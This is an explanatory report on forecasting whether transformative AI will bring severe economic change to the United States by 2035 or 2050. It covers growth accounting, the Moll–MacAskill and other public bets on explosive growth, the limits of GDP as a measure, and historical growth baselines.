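# Forecasting whether transformative AI will cause severe, economy-wide change in the coming decades

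## What is being forecast, and the economics it rests on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI has not yet had an effect of that size. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters disagree widely about how likely it is in the coming decades. Some expect AI to raise productivity by less than one percent over ten years, while others expect the economy to double within a single year during the 2030s.

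Severe, economy-wide change here means that output grows more than twice as fast as it does today, or that a large part of the working-age population has no job. Electricity and the computer caused neither, though both greatly changed work and daily life. The forecast is for the United States because most of the evidence concerns that country. It runs to the end of 2050, which allows time for slow processes to finish, and uses 2035 as an earlier checkpoint.

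### Output, productivity and tasks

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year for final buyers. Real GDP per person is GDP adjusted for inflation and divided by the population, and it is the usual stand-in for average living standards. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes it every quarter, and people now use it to settle bets about AI. The economist Ben Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others agreed on one such bet in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which specify the Bureau's series and require that the population include only humans, in case official statistics ever start counting AI systems.

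Real growth is hard to measure because an economy produces millions of different goods and services whose quantities can't simply be added together. The usual solution, as the economist Philip Trammell explains, is to weight the growth in the quantity of each good by its share of spending. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent increase in its quantity raises the total by 0.2 percent. So when a good becomes very cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, further progress in making it adds little to measured growth. Farm productivity could double again and GDP would barely move, as Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*. Trammell thinks GDP and prosperity could diverge dramatically, with self-replicating robots causing an explosion in one but not the other. Most of the debate still relies on real GDP per person,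 so its forecasts are only indirectly about how well people will live.

Output can grow because people work more hours, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because they get more out of both. Economists split it up like this:

growth of output = (labour share × growth of labour) + (capital share × growth of capital) + growth of TFP

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. If output grows 3 percent in a year, hours worked grow 1 percent, capital grows 3 percent, and labour's share of income is 60 percent, then labour contributes 0.6 percentage points and capital 1.2, which leaves 1.2 for TFP. A new data centre counts as capital, while a law firm that reviews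 more contracts with the same staff and computers adds to TFP.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In slides for a talk in May 2026, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones put capital's share at 38.2 percent, which leaves about 62 percent for labour (Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). The labour share can fall without wages falling. If output tripled while labour's share dropped from 60 to 30 percent, workers as a group would still earn 50 percent more than before.

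To work out what AI does to these totals, economists break production into tasks, units of work such as reviewing a contract, that either a person or a machine can do. Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), write the output of a single task *i* as

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

where K and L are the capital and labour at work on the task and each ψ is the output that one unit of them yields. The plus sign means that, within a task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper for the result. Automation is the switch from worker to machine, and it happens once the machine's productivity has risen far enough relative to the worker's.

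Substitution between tasks is much harder. However good a phone's design is, more design work cannot make up for the lack of a factory to build it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for a shortage of another. When it is below one, a task that is still needed but improves slowly is a weak link, which limits the output of everything that depends on it. The same logic applies within a job, since most jobs are bundles of tasks. Jones's example is radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them, on higher pay, because they do more than read scans.

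### Where the term comes from

Holden Karnofsky introduced "transformative AI" at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether AI deserved a large part of its attention. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He also gave a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of these ways:

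- It can do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

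Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that excelled at science might qualify even if it was poor at much else. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10 percent, but called the question nearly impossible to forecast.

The rough definition concerns AI's effect on the world, while much of the detailed one concerns what AI is able to do. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither strictly implies the other. AI that could do half the world's paid work would meet the detailed definition as soon as it existed, even though GDP might not have changed yet. A forecast of output and jobs therefore needs the definition based on effects.

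Readers also tend to underestimate how large a change is being forecast. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history and found that they changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

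Economists have since adopted the phrase, and some have changed its meaning. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) uses it for AI that approaches mastery of all the cognitive work humans can do, including tasks that do not exist yet. This definition requires more capable AI than Karnofsky's. In September 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American network of academic economists, published a volume with the same title by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

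### The arithmetic of growth

An economy that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)ᵗ times as large after t years. It doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which for small rates is close to 70 divided by the rate in percent.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
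| 15% | 5 years | 8 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year.

It is hard to grasp how far apart the rows are from growth rates alone, so Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise starting with levels, by deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then working back to the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich sounds bold but takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that pace would make the country a hundred times as rich as it is now. They suspect that most people who started with levels would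 arrive at much lower growth rates than people who started with rates.

Growth will not jump overnight, so it has to be faster later for the economy to double on schedule. If the economy grows at 2 percent a year for the first five years, it has to grow at about 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double in 15 years.

The exercise helps catch careless claims, but it isn't evidence about AI. Our intuitions about which levels are plausible come from living in an economy that grows at 2 percent a year. By Korinek's figure, living standards in the advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. A careful person in 1750 would presumably have found that absurd, although the rise did take more than two centuries.

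A related mistake is to confuse a higher level of output with a higher rate of growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises growth only while it spreads. Once everyone has it, output per hour stays higher but grows no faster than before. An AI that made the economy 10 percent richer over a decade would add just under one percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with technologies whose effects on growth last longer, and they regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

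### Why AI might differ from earlier machines, and why it might not

Earlier machines each took over some tasks and left people to do the rest, so labour stayed scarce and wages rose. In Korinek's account, land was the bottleneck before industrialisation and human labour was cheap; then machines became reproducible and labour became the bottleneck. AI and robots that could replace labour in general would make labour reproducible too, and output could grow as fast as people, or machines, built more of them. Software, unlike workers, can also be copied. Jones (2025) explains in *AI and Economic Growth* that making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, whereas any number of people can use one new idea at once. If AI systems can find ideas and firms can run billions of them as research assistants, the supply of researchers no longer depends on the number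 of people. Trammell and Korinek (2023) find in their survey of the theory, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

The evidence against such a break is that engines, electricity and semiconductors automated one task after another over a century and a half while US growth stayed near 2 percent. In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Similar weak links could hold AI back, and greater intelligence cannot remove some of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*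 (2026) mentions land, natural resources, and the slowness of organisations and politics. Jones also sees a real possibility that growth would have slowed without the great inventions, because ideas are getting harder to find, and that AI might be just the latest invention the economy needs to stay at 2 percent. He still leans towards profound change over 25 years. The case for a break depends on *full* automation, or something close to it, and every earlier technology stopped well short of that.

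### Three portraits of opinion

Daron Acemoglu of MIT is the economist best known for expecting AI to have little economic effect. He estimated in 2024 that AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.7 percent in total over ten years (cited in Wachter and Wachter, 2026). On this view, the economy of 2035 will look much like today's, with better software and some displaced workers. Acemoglu still grants that current models have impressive capabilities, but he worries that the laboratories are building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence (*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans, 2026).

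Other economists expect AI to have a large effect, comparable to that of electricity or the computer. Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimate in *AI and Growth*, by analogy with past technological revolutions, that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. That would amount to a great deal of money over a working life, and many occupations would change, but most adults would still work for a living. Moll and Imas are at the upper end of this group. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI's capabilities, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even that baseline borders on severe change, so there is no sharp boundary between this view and forecasts of severe change.

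Many people who build AI expect economic growth far above historical rates. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more. Some academic models produce similar numbers. Cunningham's (2025) compilation of forecasts of AI's effect on growth includes a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year while wages fall by about 85 percent. Most income would then come from owning assets, and the living standards of people without assets would depend on politics.

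Cunningham divides the forecasters into two camps, with AI insiders in one and economists and institutions in the other. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two camps still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that this is due more to their starting beliefs than to their beliefs about AI. If that is right, it helps for forecasters to state their starting beliefs and keep them separate from the evidence that follows.

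### The steps of a forecast

Karnofsky complained that experts in surveys mostly answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into pieces that someone could investigate. A forecast of AI's economic effects breaks into pieces in a fairly natural order. The forecaster first defines the outcome precisely enough that people will later agree on whether it happened, and checks how often anything like it has happened before. The forecaster then estimates what AI will be able to do and when, and uses economics to work out the gain from automating a given share of work. Weak links in production may shrink that gain, and feedback loops, such as AI that helps to build better AI, may enlarge it. The forecaster also has to allow for the time firms and people take to put a new capability to use. The result can be compared with the economic data so far and with the forecasts of experts and financial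 markets. Finally, the forecaster combines all this into a probability and revises it as evidence comes in.

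## Defining the outcome so that a forecast can be scored

A forecaster who says that AI will "transform the economy" by 2050 could claim to be right in almost any future. The claim becomes testable once the forecaster names a measure, a threshold, a place, a deadline and a data source, and says beforehand how to treat recoveries from recessions and later revisions to the statistics. Several of these choices can change whether the forecast counts as correct.

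### Measure, threshold, place and deadline

The measure should be real GDP, because inflation alone can double GDP in current dollars within a decade. US consumer spending per person doubled in current dollars between 1970 and 1978 but rose only 24 percent after inflation, according to official figures in DBnomics' *Selected Per Capita Product and Income Series in Current and Chained Dollars* (2025). Manifold's *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double*, a question on a site where people trade mostly with play money, does not adjust for inflation.

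For the threshold, the forecast sorts possible futures into two bands and marks off the extreme end of the upper one:

- In the moderate-impact outcome, AI's effects stay within the range of earlier technologies, and the economy reaches neither of the two marks that follow.
- In the high-impact outcome, US real GDP per person grows by 5 percent a year or more on average over five years, or the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs stays ten percentage points below its 2025 level for a full year.
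- Explosive growth is the extreme form of the high-impact outcome, with yearly growth about ten times today's rate. For the world economy that means about 30 percent, Davidson's threshold.

Five years of 5 percent growth would raise output per person by 28 percent. US output per person has not grown that fast over any five-year period since 1950. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual figures, the best five-year average for real GDP per person was about 4.4 percent a year, from 1961 to 1966. The best for consumer spending per person was 4.1 percent, from 1963 to 1968. Averages over longer periods are far lower, at 2.5 percent a year from 1959 to 1989 and 1.5 percent from 1989 to 2019, calculated from Bureau figures copied by the blog The Dangerous Economist (2021).

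The mark uses a five-year average because a threshold of 5 percent in any one year would have counted two recoveries from recession as severe change. U.S. real GDP per person grew 5.2 percent in 1959 and 5.8 percent in 2021. The 2021 figure comes from FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2025), a page in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Any threshold, such as growth of 5 percent a year, is arbitrary for outcomes close to it. A decade of growth at 4.5 percent, the middle of the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, would make the country 55 percent richer and still count as moderate. A forecast is more useful if it gives probabilities for several growth rates instead of only for 5 percent.

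The employment mark is based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, an age range that leaves out most students and pensioners. The unemployment rate would be a worse choice because it doesn't count people who have given up looking for work. Roughly four in five people in this age group had a job in 2025, so the mark corresponds to about seven in ten. The 2008 recession lowered the share by only about five points. The pandemic lowered it by about eleven in the spring of 2020, but the share had recovered most of that loss by the end of the year, so the full-year requirement excludes that episode.

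Forecasting output for the United States has an advantage over forecasting world output because American data are quick and uniform. Statisticians have to assemble world output from the accounts of some 200 countries, which use different currencies and report with long delays. World output is also harder to move. The United States produces about a quarter of it, so American growth of 30 percent would add only 7 or 8 percentage points to world growth if growth elsewhere stayed the same.

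Because the threshold is a five-year average, growth has to rise well before the deadline or rise sharply near it. Steady growth of 5 percent has to start by 2031 to count by the end of 2035, and by 2046 to count by the end of 2050. A boom that starts later has to be faster. If growth stayed at 2 percent until the end of 2048, it would have to reach 9.7 percent in each of the next two years to meet the 2050 deadline.

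### Recoveries and revisions

Several years of fast growth may be only a recovery from a slump. Real consumer spending per person in the United States fell 21 percent between 1929 and 1933, then grew 6.1 percent a year until 1937, which only returned it to its 1929 level. To exclude such cases, a five-year period should count only if it ends at least 28 percent above the country's highest level before the period began.

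The official figures also change after publication. In May 2026 the Bureau put growth in real GDP per person over the year to the third quarter of 2025 at 1.8 percent, but by October it had raised the figure to 2.1 percent (FRED, *Real gross domestic product per capita*, 2026). Annualised GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 rose from 1.62 percent in the second estimate to 2.09 percent in the third (Advisor Perspectives, *GDP Per Capita*, 2026). Revisions of this size are irrelevant to a forecast of 30 percent growth but could decide a close call at 5 percent, so a question should name the data release that will be used to score it.

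### The bet of August 2026

MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen had to deal with all these matters when they bet against Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure up to one year earlier, which is the figure from a year earlier if output has been rising steadily. Output per person was $67,513, in 2017 dollars, in the last quarter of 2023 (FRED's figure at the time), so a win one year later would have required about $77,640. Actual growth in 2024 was 1.9 percent.

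After a recession, the previous peak is further back than the year-earlier level and harder to beat. In the second quarter of 2021, real consumer spending per person was 16.7 percent higher than a year before, but only 4.5 percent above its pre-pandemic peak. If the bet had been about consumer spending and had used a year-on-year comparison, the rebound from reopening would have been enough to win it.

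Moll posted the clause about peaks and MacAskill posted the humans-only clause, each to the benefit of his own side. The humans-only clause protects MacAskill because counting billions of AI systems as people would make measured output per person collapse even in a boom.

The bet settles as soon as a release from the Bureau shows a qualifying quarter. If reported growth is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the third estimate, and later revisions do not change the result. If the Bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides the outcome.

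MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. For every dollar at risk, then, the fast-growth side stands to gain four. If *p* is the probability of fast growth, the bet is fair when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

4 × *p* = 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/5, or 20 percent

If only money mattered, anyone who put the probability above 20 percent would want MacAskill's side of the bet, and anyone who put it below would want Moll's, so neither side has to believe in 20 percent itself. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported in November that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was now on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson on the other, with Moll risking $80,000 to win $20,000, which is the same odds.

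The 20 percent is also not the probability of a high-impact outcome. MacAskill's side could win the bet with one year of 15 percent growth and four years of 2 percent, even though that averages 4.5 percent, below the 5 percent mark. They would lose it after six straight years of 14 percent growth, which would more than double output per person.

### Other public bets

| Bet, with the side expecting drastic change first | Event | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even probability |
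|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US real GDP per person 15% above its previous peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett v. Sanders | World output or energy use 30% above its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $1,000 v. $4,000, in index-fund shares | 20% |
| Barnett v. Caplan | World output 30% above its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | $500 v. $2,000, in shares | 20% |
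| Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 v. $5,000 | 17% |

Matthew Barnett, who thinks there is a decent chance that AI will greatly accelerate economic growth by 2043, made the first of his two bets with Ted Sanders, who sees very little chance of it. Their energy clause partly protects Barnett against flaws in the output statistics, because machines in widespread use would consume a lot of energy even if nobody put a price on what they made. The economist Bryan Caplan left the clause out of his own bet with Barnett. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he reasonably asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade, but Barnett needs only 30 percent growth to win.

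Karnofsky can win without an explosive year, since output quadruples in 20 years at an average growth rate of 7.2 percent. He also wins if output halves. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the full terms, which concern output "conceptually, as opposed to officially" and make Caplan himself the judge. He promises to count production that official statistics might omit, such as things AI systems build in space for no human customer. This guards against bad statistics, but the result then depends on Caplan's judgement, and he has $5,000 at stake. The August 2026 bet has the opposite weakness, because its parties must accept whatever the Bureau publishes.

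The four bets cover very different events, yet their break-even probabilities all lie between 17 and 20 percent, probably because the bettors chose convenient round odds. Other forecasts of 30 percent world growth before 2043 vary widely. The 43 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Barnett's side 15 percent, while Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a small play-money market, stood at 45 percent.

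A bet can also have too many conditions. The writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a wager that the US economy would still be normal in February 2029, and Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions that must all hold. Most are very loose. For example, unemployment may reach 18 percent, and output may grow 35 percent in three years, or more than 10 percent a year. Yet if each condition had a 97 percent chance and they were independent, all 17 would hold only 60 percent of the time, which is the chance Manifold's traders gave deBoer. The economist Arnold Kling arrived at about the same number. In *AI and the Economy*, he worries most about the condition that no "occupational category" may lose half its jobs, because some tiny category might lose that many.

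### Why betting odds are a distorted measure of belief

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a blog post that sides with Moll, quotes its author's quip that a bet is "a tax on bullshit". Bets discourage exaggeration, but bettors also care about what the money will be worth to them, which in this case depends on who wins.

In a boom almost everyone is richer, so an extra dollar matters less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who treat interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI, apply the same logic to saving, since people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save today. If a dollar in a boom is worth half as much to the bettors as a dollar without one, the August bet is fair when 4 × ½ × *p* = 1 − *p*, which gives a probability of 33 percent instead of 20. If it is worth a quarter as much, the probability is 50 percent. The parties adjust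 their stakes for consumer prices, but that preserves only what the money can buy, not how much it matters to them. MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, probably for work on AI safety, and it is hard to guess how useful $40,000 would be to that cause after a growth explosion.

Barnett's bets pay out in shares because, as Caplan explains, $2,000 would be "a trivial sum in 2043" if Barnett were right. Paying in shares also changes the odds. If shares rose tenfold in a boom and only doubled without one, Caplan would either pay $20,000 or receive $1,000. At those odds of 20 to 1, the break-even probability drops to about 5 percent before any allowance for the lower value of money.

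Nobody can collect on a bet after a catastrophe, so Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity, had the sceptic pay first. Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. This is in effect a 13-year loan at 5.5 percent interest above inflation. An ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so if Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2 percent above inflation, that loan would have been cheaper however likely he thought catastrophe was. If other lenders would have charged him 6 percent, Caplan's money would have been cheaper even if the chance was zero. We can therefore infer very little about either man's beliefs from the odds alone.

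Investments also don't show whether investors fear a catastrophe. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, writes that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to be enormously powerful, and their investments would pay off only if it turns out well.

Long bets also either tie up money or require trust. The August bet has no escrow, so the stakes don't sit idle, but the winners will have to trust the losers to pay, possibly as late as 2034. Some people also bet for publicity. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one commenter thought Colbourn could have found far better odds but valued the wager as a signal.

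### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures goods and services at the prices people pay for them. A free AI tutor adds to GDP only through whatever advertising or other revenue supports it, even if a pupil learns as much from it as from a teacher who charges $60 an hour.

Collapsing prices cause a subtler problem, because measured real output then depends on whether statisticians treat the cheaper version as the same product. Suppose Americans buy a million wills a year from lawyers at $500 each, and AI brings the price down to $5. Spending on wills falls from $500 million to $5 million. If statisticians treat the new will as the same product, they record a 99 percent fall in price and no change in real output. If they treat it as a different product, they record a 99 percent fall in real output, even though just as many people have wills.

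GDP excludes unpaid work that people do at home. If someone stops paying an accountant $300 and does the tax return with a chatbot, GDP falls by $300 even though the return still gets done. GDP can also overstate gains. If families paid for robots to do the cooking and childcare they now do themselves, GDP would rise by the full price of the service, although the families were already doing much of that work.

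Moll and Imas have doubts about double-digit growth, but they accept that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI. Slow GDP growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI had done little for people, though it would still settle a bet on GDP.

### Severe change without fast growth

Workers can lose their jobs to machines that are barely better than they are. If AI did the work of one employee in eight for 5 percent less than their wages, firms would save less than half a percent of GDP. If none of those people found other work, the employment rate would fall by about ten percentage points. The definition includes the employment mark to cover this case.

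Labour's share of income could collapse without the economy reaching either mark. Korinek said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI may make us a lot wealthier but also reduce the role of labour. Suppose output per person grows 2 percent a year for a decade while the labour share drops from 60 to 40 percent. Output per person would be 22 percent higher and income from work 19 percent lower. If people kept their jobs at lower pay, the two marks would put that decade in the moderate-impact band despite the workers' loss of income. A forecaster should ask about the labour share separately, for example whether it falls ten percentage points below its 2025 level.

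Disasters are the hardest case, because output per person can rise when people die, and after human extinction there would be no statistics at all. In a standard textbook model, output is *K*⁰·⁴*L*⁰·⁶, where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, so output per worker is (*K*/*L*)⁰·⁴. If half the population died and every machine survived, capital per worker would double and output per worker would rise by about 32 percent (a factor of 2⁰·⁴), enough to pass the 5 percent mark. In practice such a disaster would wreck much of the economy too, but anyone scoring a forecast by output per person alone could mistake it for prosperity.

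Karnofsky's bet counts a boom and a collapse alike. That suits his purpose of capturing the idea that things will get "extremely crazy", but the resulting probability is little use to anyone who needs to know which of the two to prepare for. A cleaner approach is to make catastrophe a separate outcome, defined as AI killing a large part of the population or halving world output. The probabilities of the moderate-impact and high-impact outcomes then apply only if no such catastrophe happens, and they add up to 100 percent. Someone who puts catastrophe at 5 percent, and a high-impact outcome at 30 percent if the world avoids catastrophe, gives the high-impact outcome 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 percent overall.

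Finally, whoever writes the question has to specify whether AI must be the cause. A war or a pandemic could keep employment ten points down for a year even if AI played no part, and Karnofsky could win his bet because of a nuclear war. This requirement hardly matters for the growth mark, since it is difficult to think of anything other than AI that would make the United States grow at 5 percent for five years. But the employment mark needs the extra condition that AI was the main reason for the fall, and a judge named in advance to decide whether it was.

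## Starting from the historical record of growth

Before considering AI, a forecaster can ask how often growth has sped up as much as the high-impact outcome requires. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this taking the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out, while an inside view starts from the details of the case at hand. They found that adding the outside view makes forecasts more accurate. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) applies this approach to the world economy. The hard part is deciding which cases are similar. A forecaster could choose the rich countries since 1870, the poor countries that caught up with them, or the whole world since the beginnings of farming. The estimated chance of such an acceleration by 2050 ranges from under 1 percent to about two in three, depending on that choice.

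### Steady growth in the rich countries

US growth has been about 2 percent a year since 1870, and Roodman puts the average since 1820 at 1.7 percent. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debated in 2023 how far this record should guide expectations about AI. Clancy, an economist, argued for caution because growth had stayed steady through electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer. Growth ran far above 5 percent a year in the early 1940s, but only temporarily, as the government mobilised a depressed economy for war.

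Smaller changes in trend are also rare. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who assumes that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. On that assumption, the US trend changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after industry had adopted electricity on a large scale. The trend in British output per person changed twice between 1600 and 1914, in the late seventeenth century and around 1830.

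Nobody has a satisfying explanation for this record, which weakens it as a guide. In most theories of growth, as Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving explains, the rate stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and a slightly different value sends growth towards zero or infinity. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, while growth in output per person barely changed. This counts against the explanation that steady population growth has produced a steady flow of new ideas. A forecaster who extends the 2 percent trend is therefore assuming that its unknown causes will persist.

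### Countries that caught up

Some economies have grown at 8 to 10 percent a year for decades. Japan did so after the Second World War, followed by South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, and then China. Tamay Besiroglu, the research scientist who debated Clancy, sees these cases as a reason not to start from a very low probability. They do show that people can build, train and reorganise fast enough to double an economy about every eight years.

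However, these countries were adopting machines and methods that others had already invented, and Japan's growth slowed once it had caught up. The United States has no more advanced economy to copy, so the comparison would apply to it only if AI created a wide gap between what the economy produces and what it could produce with known technology. Even then, growth might not be fast, because most poor countries have had such a gap for generations without closing it quickly.

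Even China never sustained economic growth above 10 percent a year, a third of the threshold for explosive growth. Davidson doesn't find this decisive, because the world economy's 3 percent growth in 1900 was also unprecedented.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Over the very long run, growth has accelerated. According to Davidson, the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred years, around the Industrial Revolution, to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent a year within decades.

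The usual explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that more people come up with more ideas, that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, and that better technology feeds more people. The growth rate of the population should then be proportional to its size. Kremer tested this on five regions that had no contact with one another for some 10,000 years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their original populations. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 120. But five cases are few, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

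Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer account of the same research, uses a simple example to show why the loop speeds up. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice the workers and factories would double output by themselves, and technology that is twice as good doubles it again, so output reaches four. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. The inputs have tripled, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

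In general form, the growth rate of population or output, *y*, depends on its own size:

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*ᴮ

Here *s* is a constant and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and *y* grows exponentially. If B is above zero, the solution is

*y* = [*s*B(T − *t*)]^(−1/B)

where *t* is the date and T is a fixed year in the future. As *t* approaches T, the bracket shrinks to zero and *y* goes to infinity. The growth rate at any date is 1 / [B(T − *t*)], so it doubles each time the remaining years halve.

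Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the best-known example in 1960. They fitted a curve with B equal to one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that they chose the day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The curve gives world population as about 180 billion divided by the number of years left until that date. The table compares the curve with Kremer's population estimates, as reproduced by Equitable Growth, and with a current figure for 2025.

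| Year | Population on the curve | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 340 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 650 million | 720 million |
| 1950 | 2.3 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.7 billion | 6 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, gives a formula in which world population becomes infinite on the date in the title. The formula tracks four and a half centuries of accelerating population growth fairly well, but within the next 25 years its estimate is too high by a factor of twelve. The predicted date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

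Roodman applied the equation to world output since 10,000 BCE and added random shocks, so that history could have gone differently. He estimates B at 0.55, compared with 1.22 in Kremer's work on population. In his model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman reads this result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, not as a literal prediction of infinite output. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated boom turned into a crash.

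*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes history as a series of steady growth rates, each much faster than the last, and so avoids projecting infinite output. In Hanson's preferred version, from a 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and industry is settling towards a doubling every 6.3 years. If the next jump is as large as earlier ones, output will double about every two weeks. The candidate dates for that jump run from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past era sets the pattern and how one measures its length. This wide range is based on only two past transitions between economic eras.

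### Why the loop broke

The feedback loop depends on extra output leading to more people. In rich countries this stopped around 1880, when families began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, and the rest of the world followed later. Extra output now makes people richer and better educated instead of increasing their number. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, and the world population growth rate has halved since its peak of 2.1 percent in 1968.

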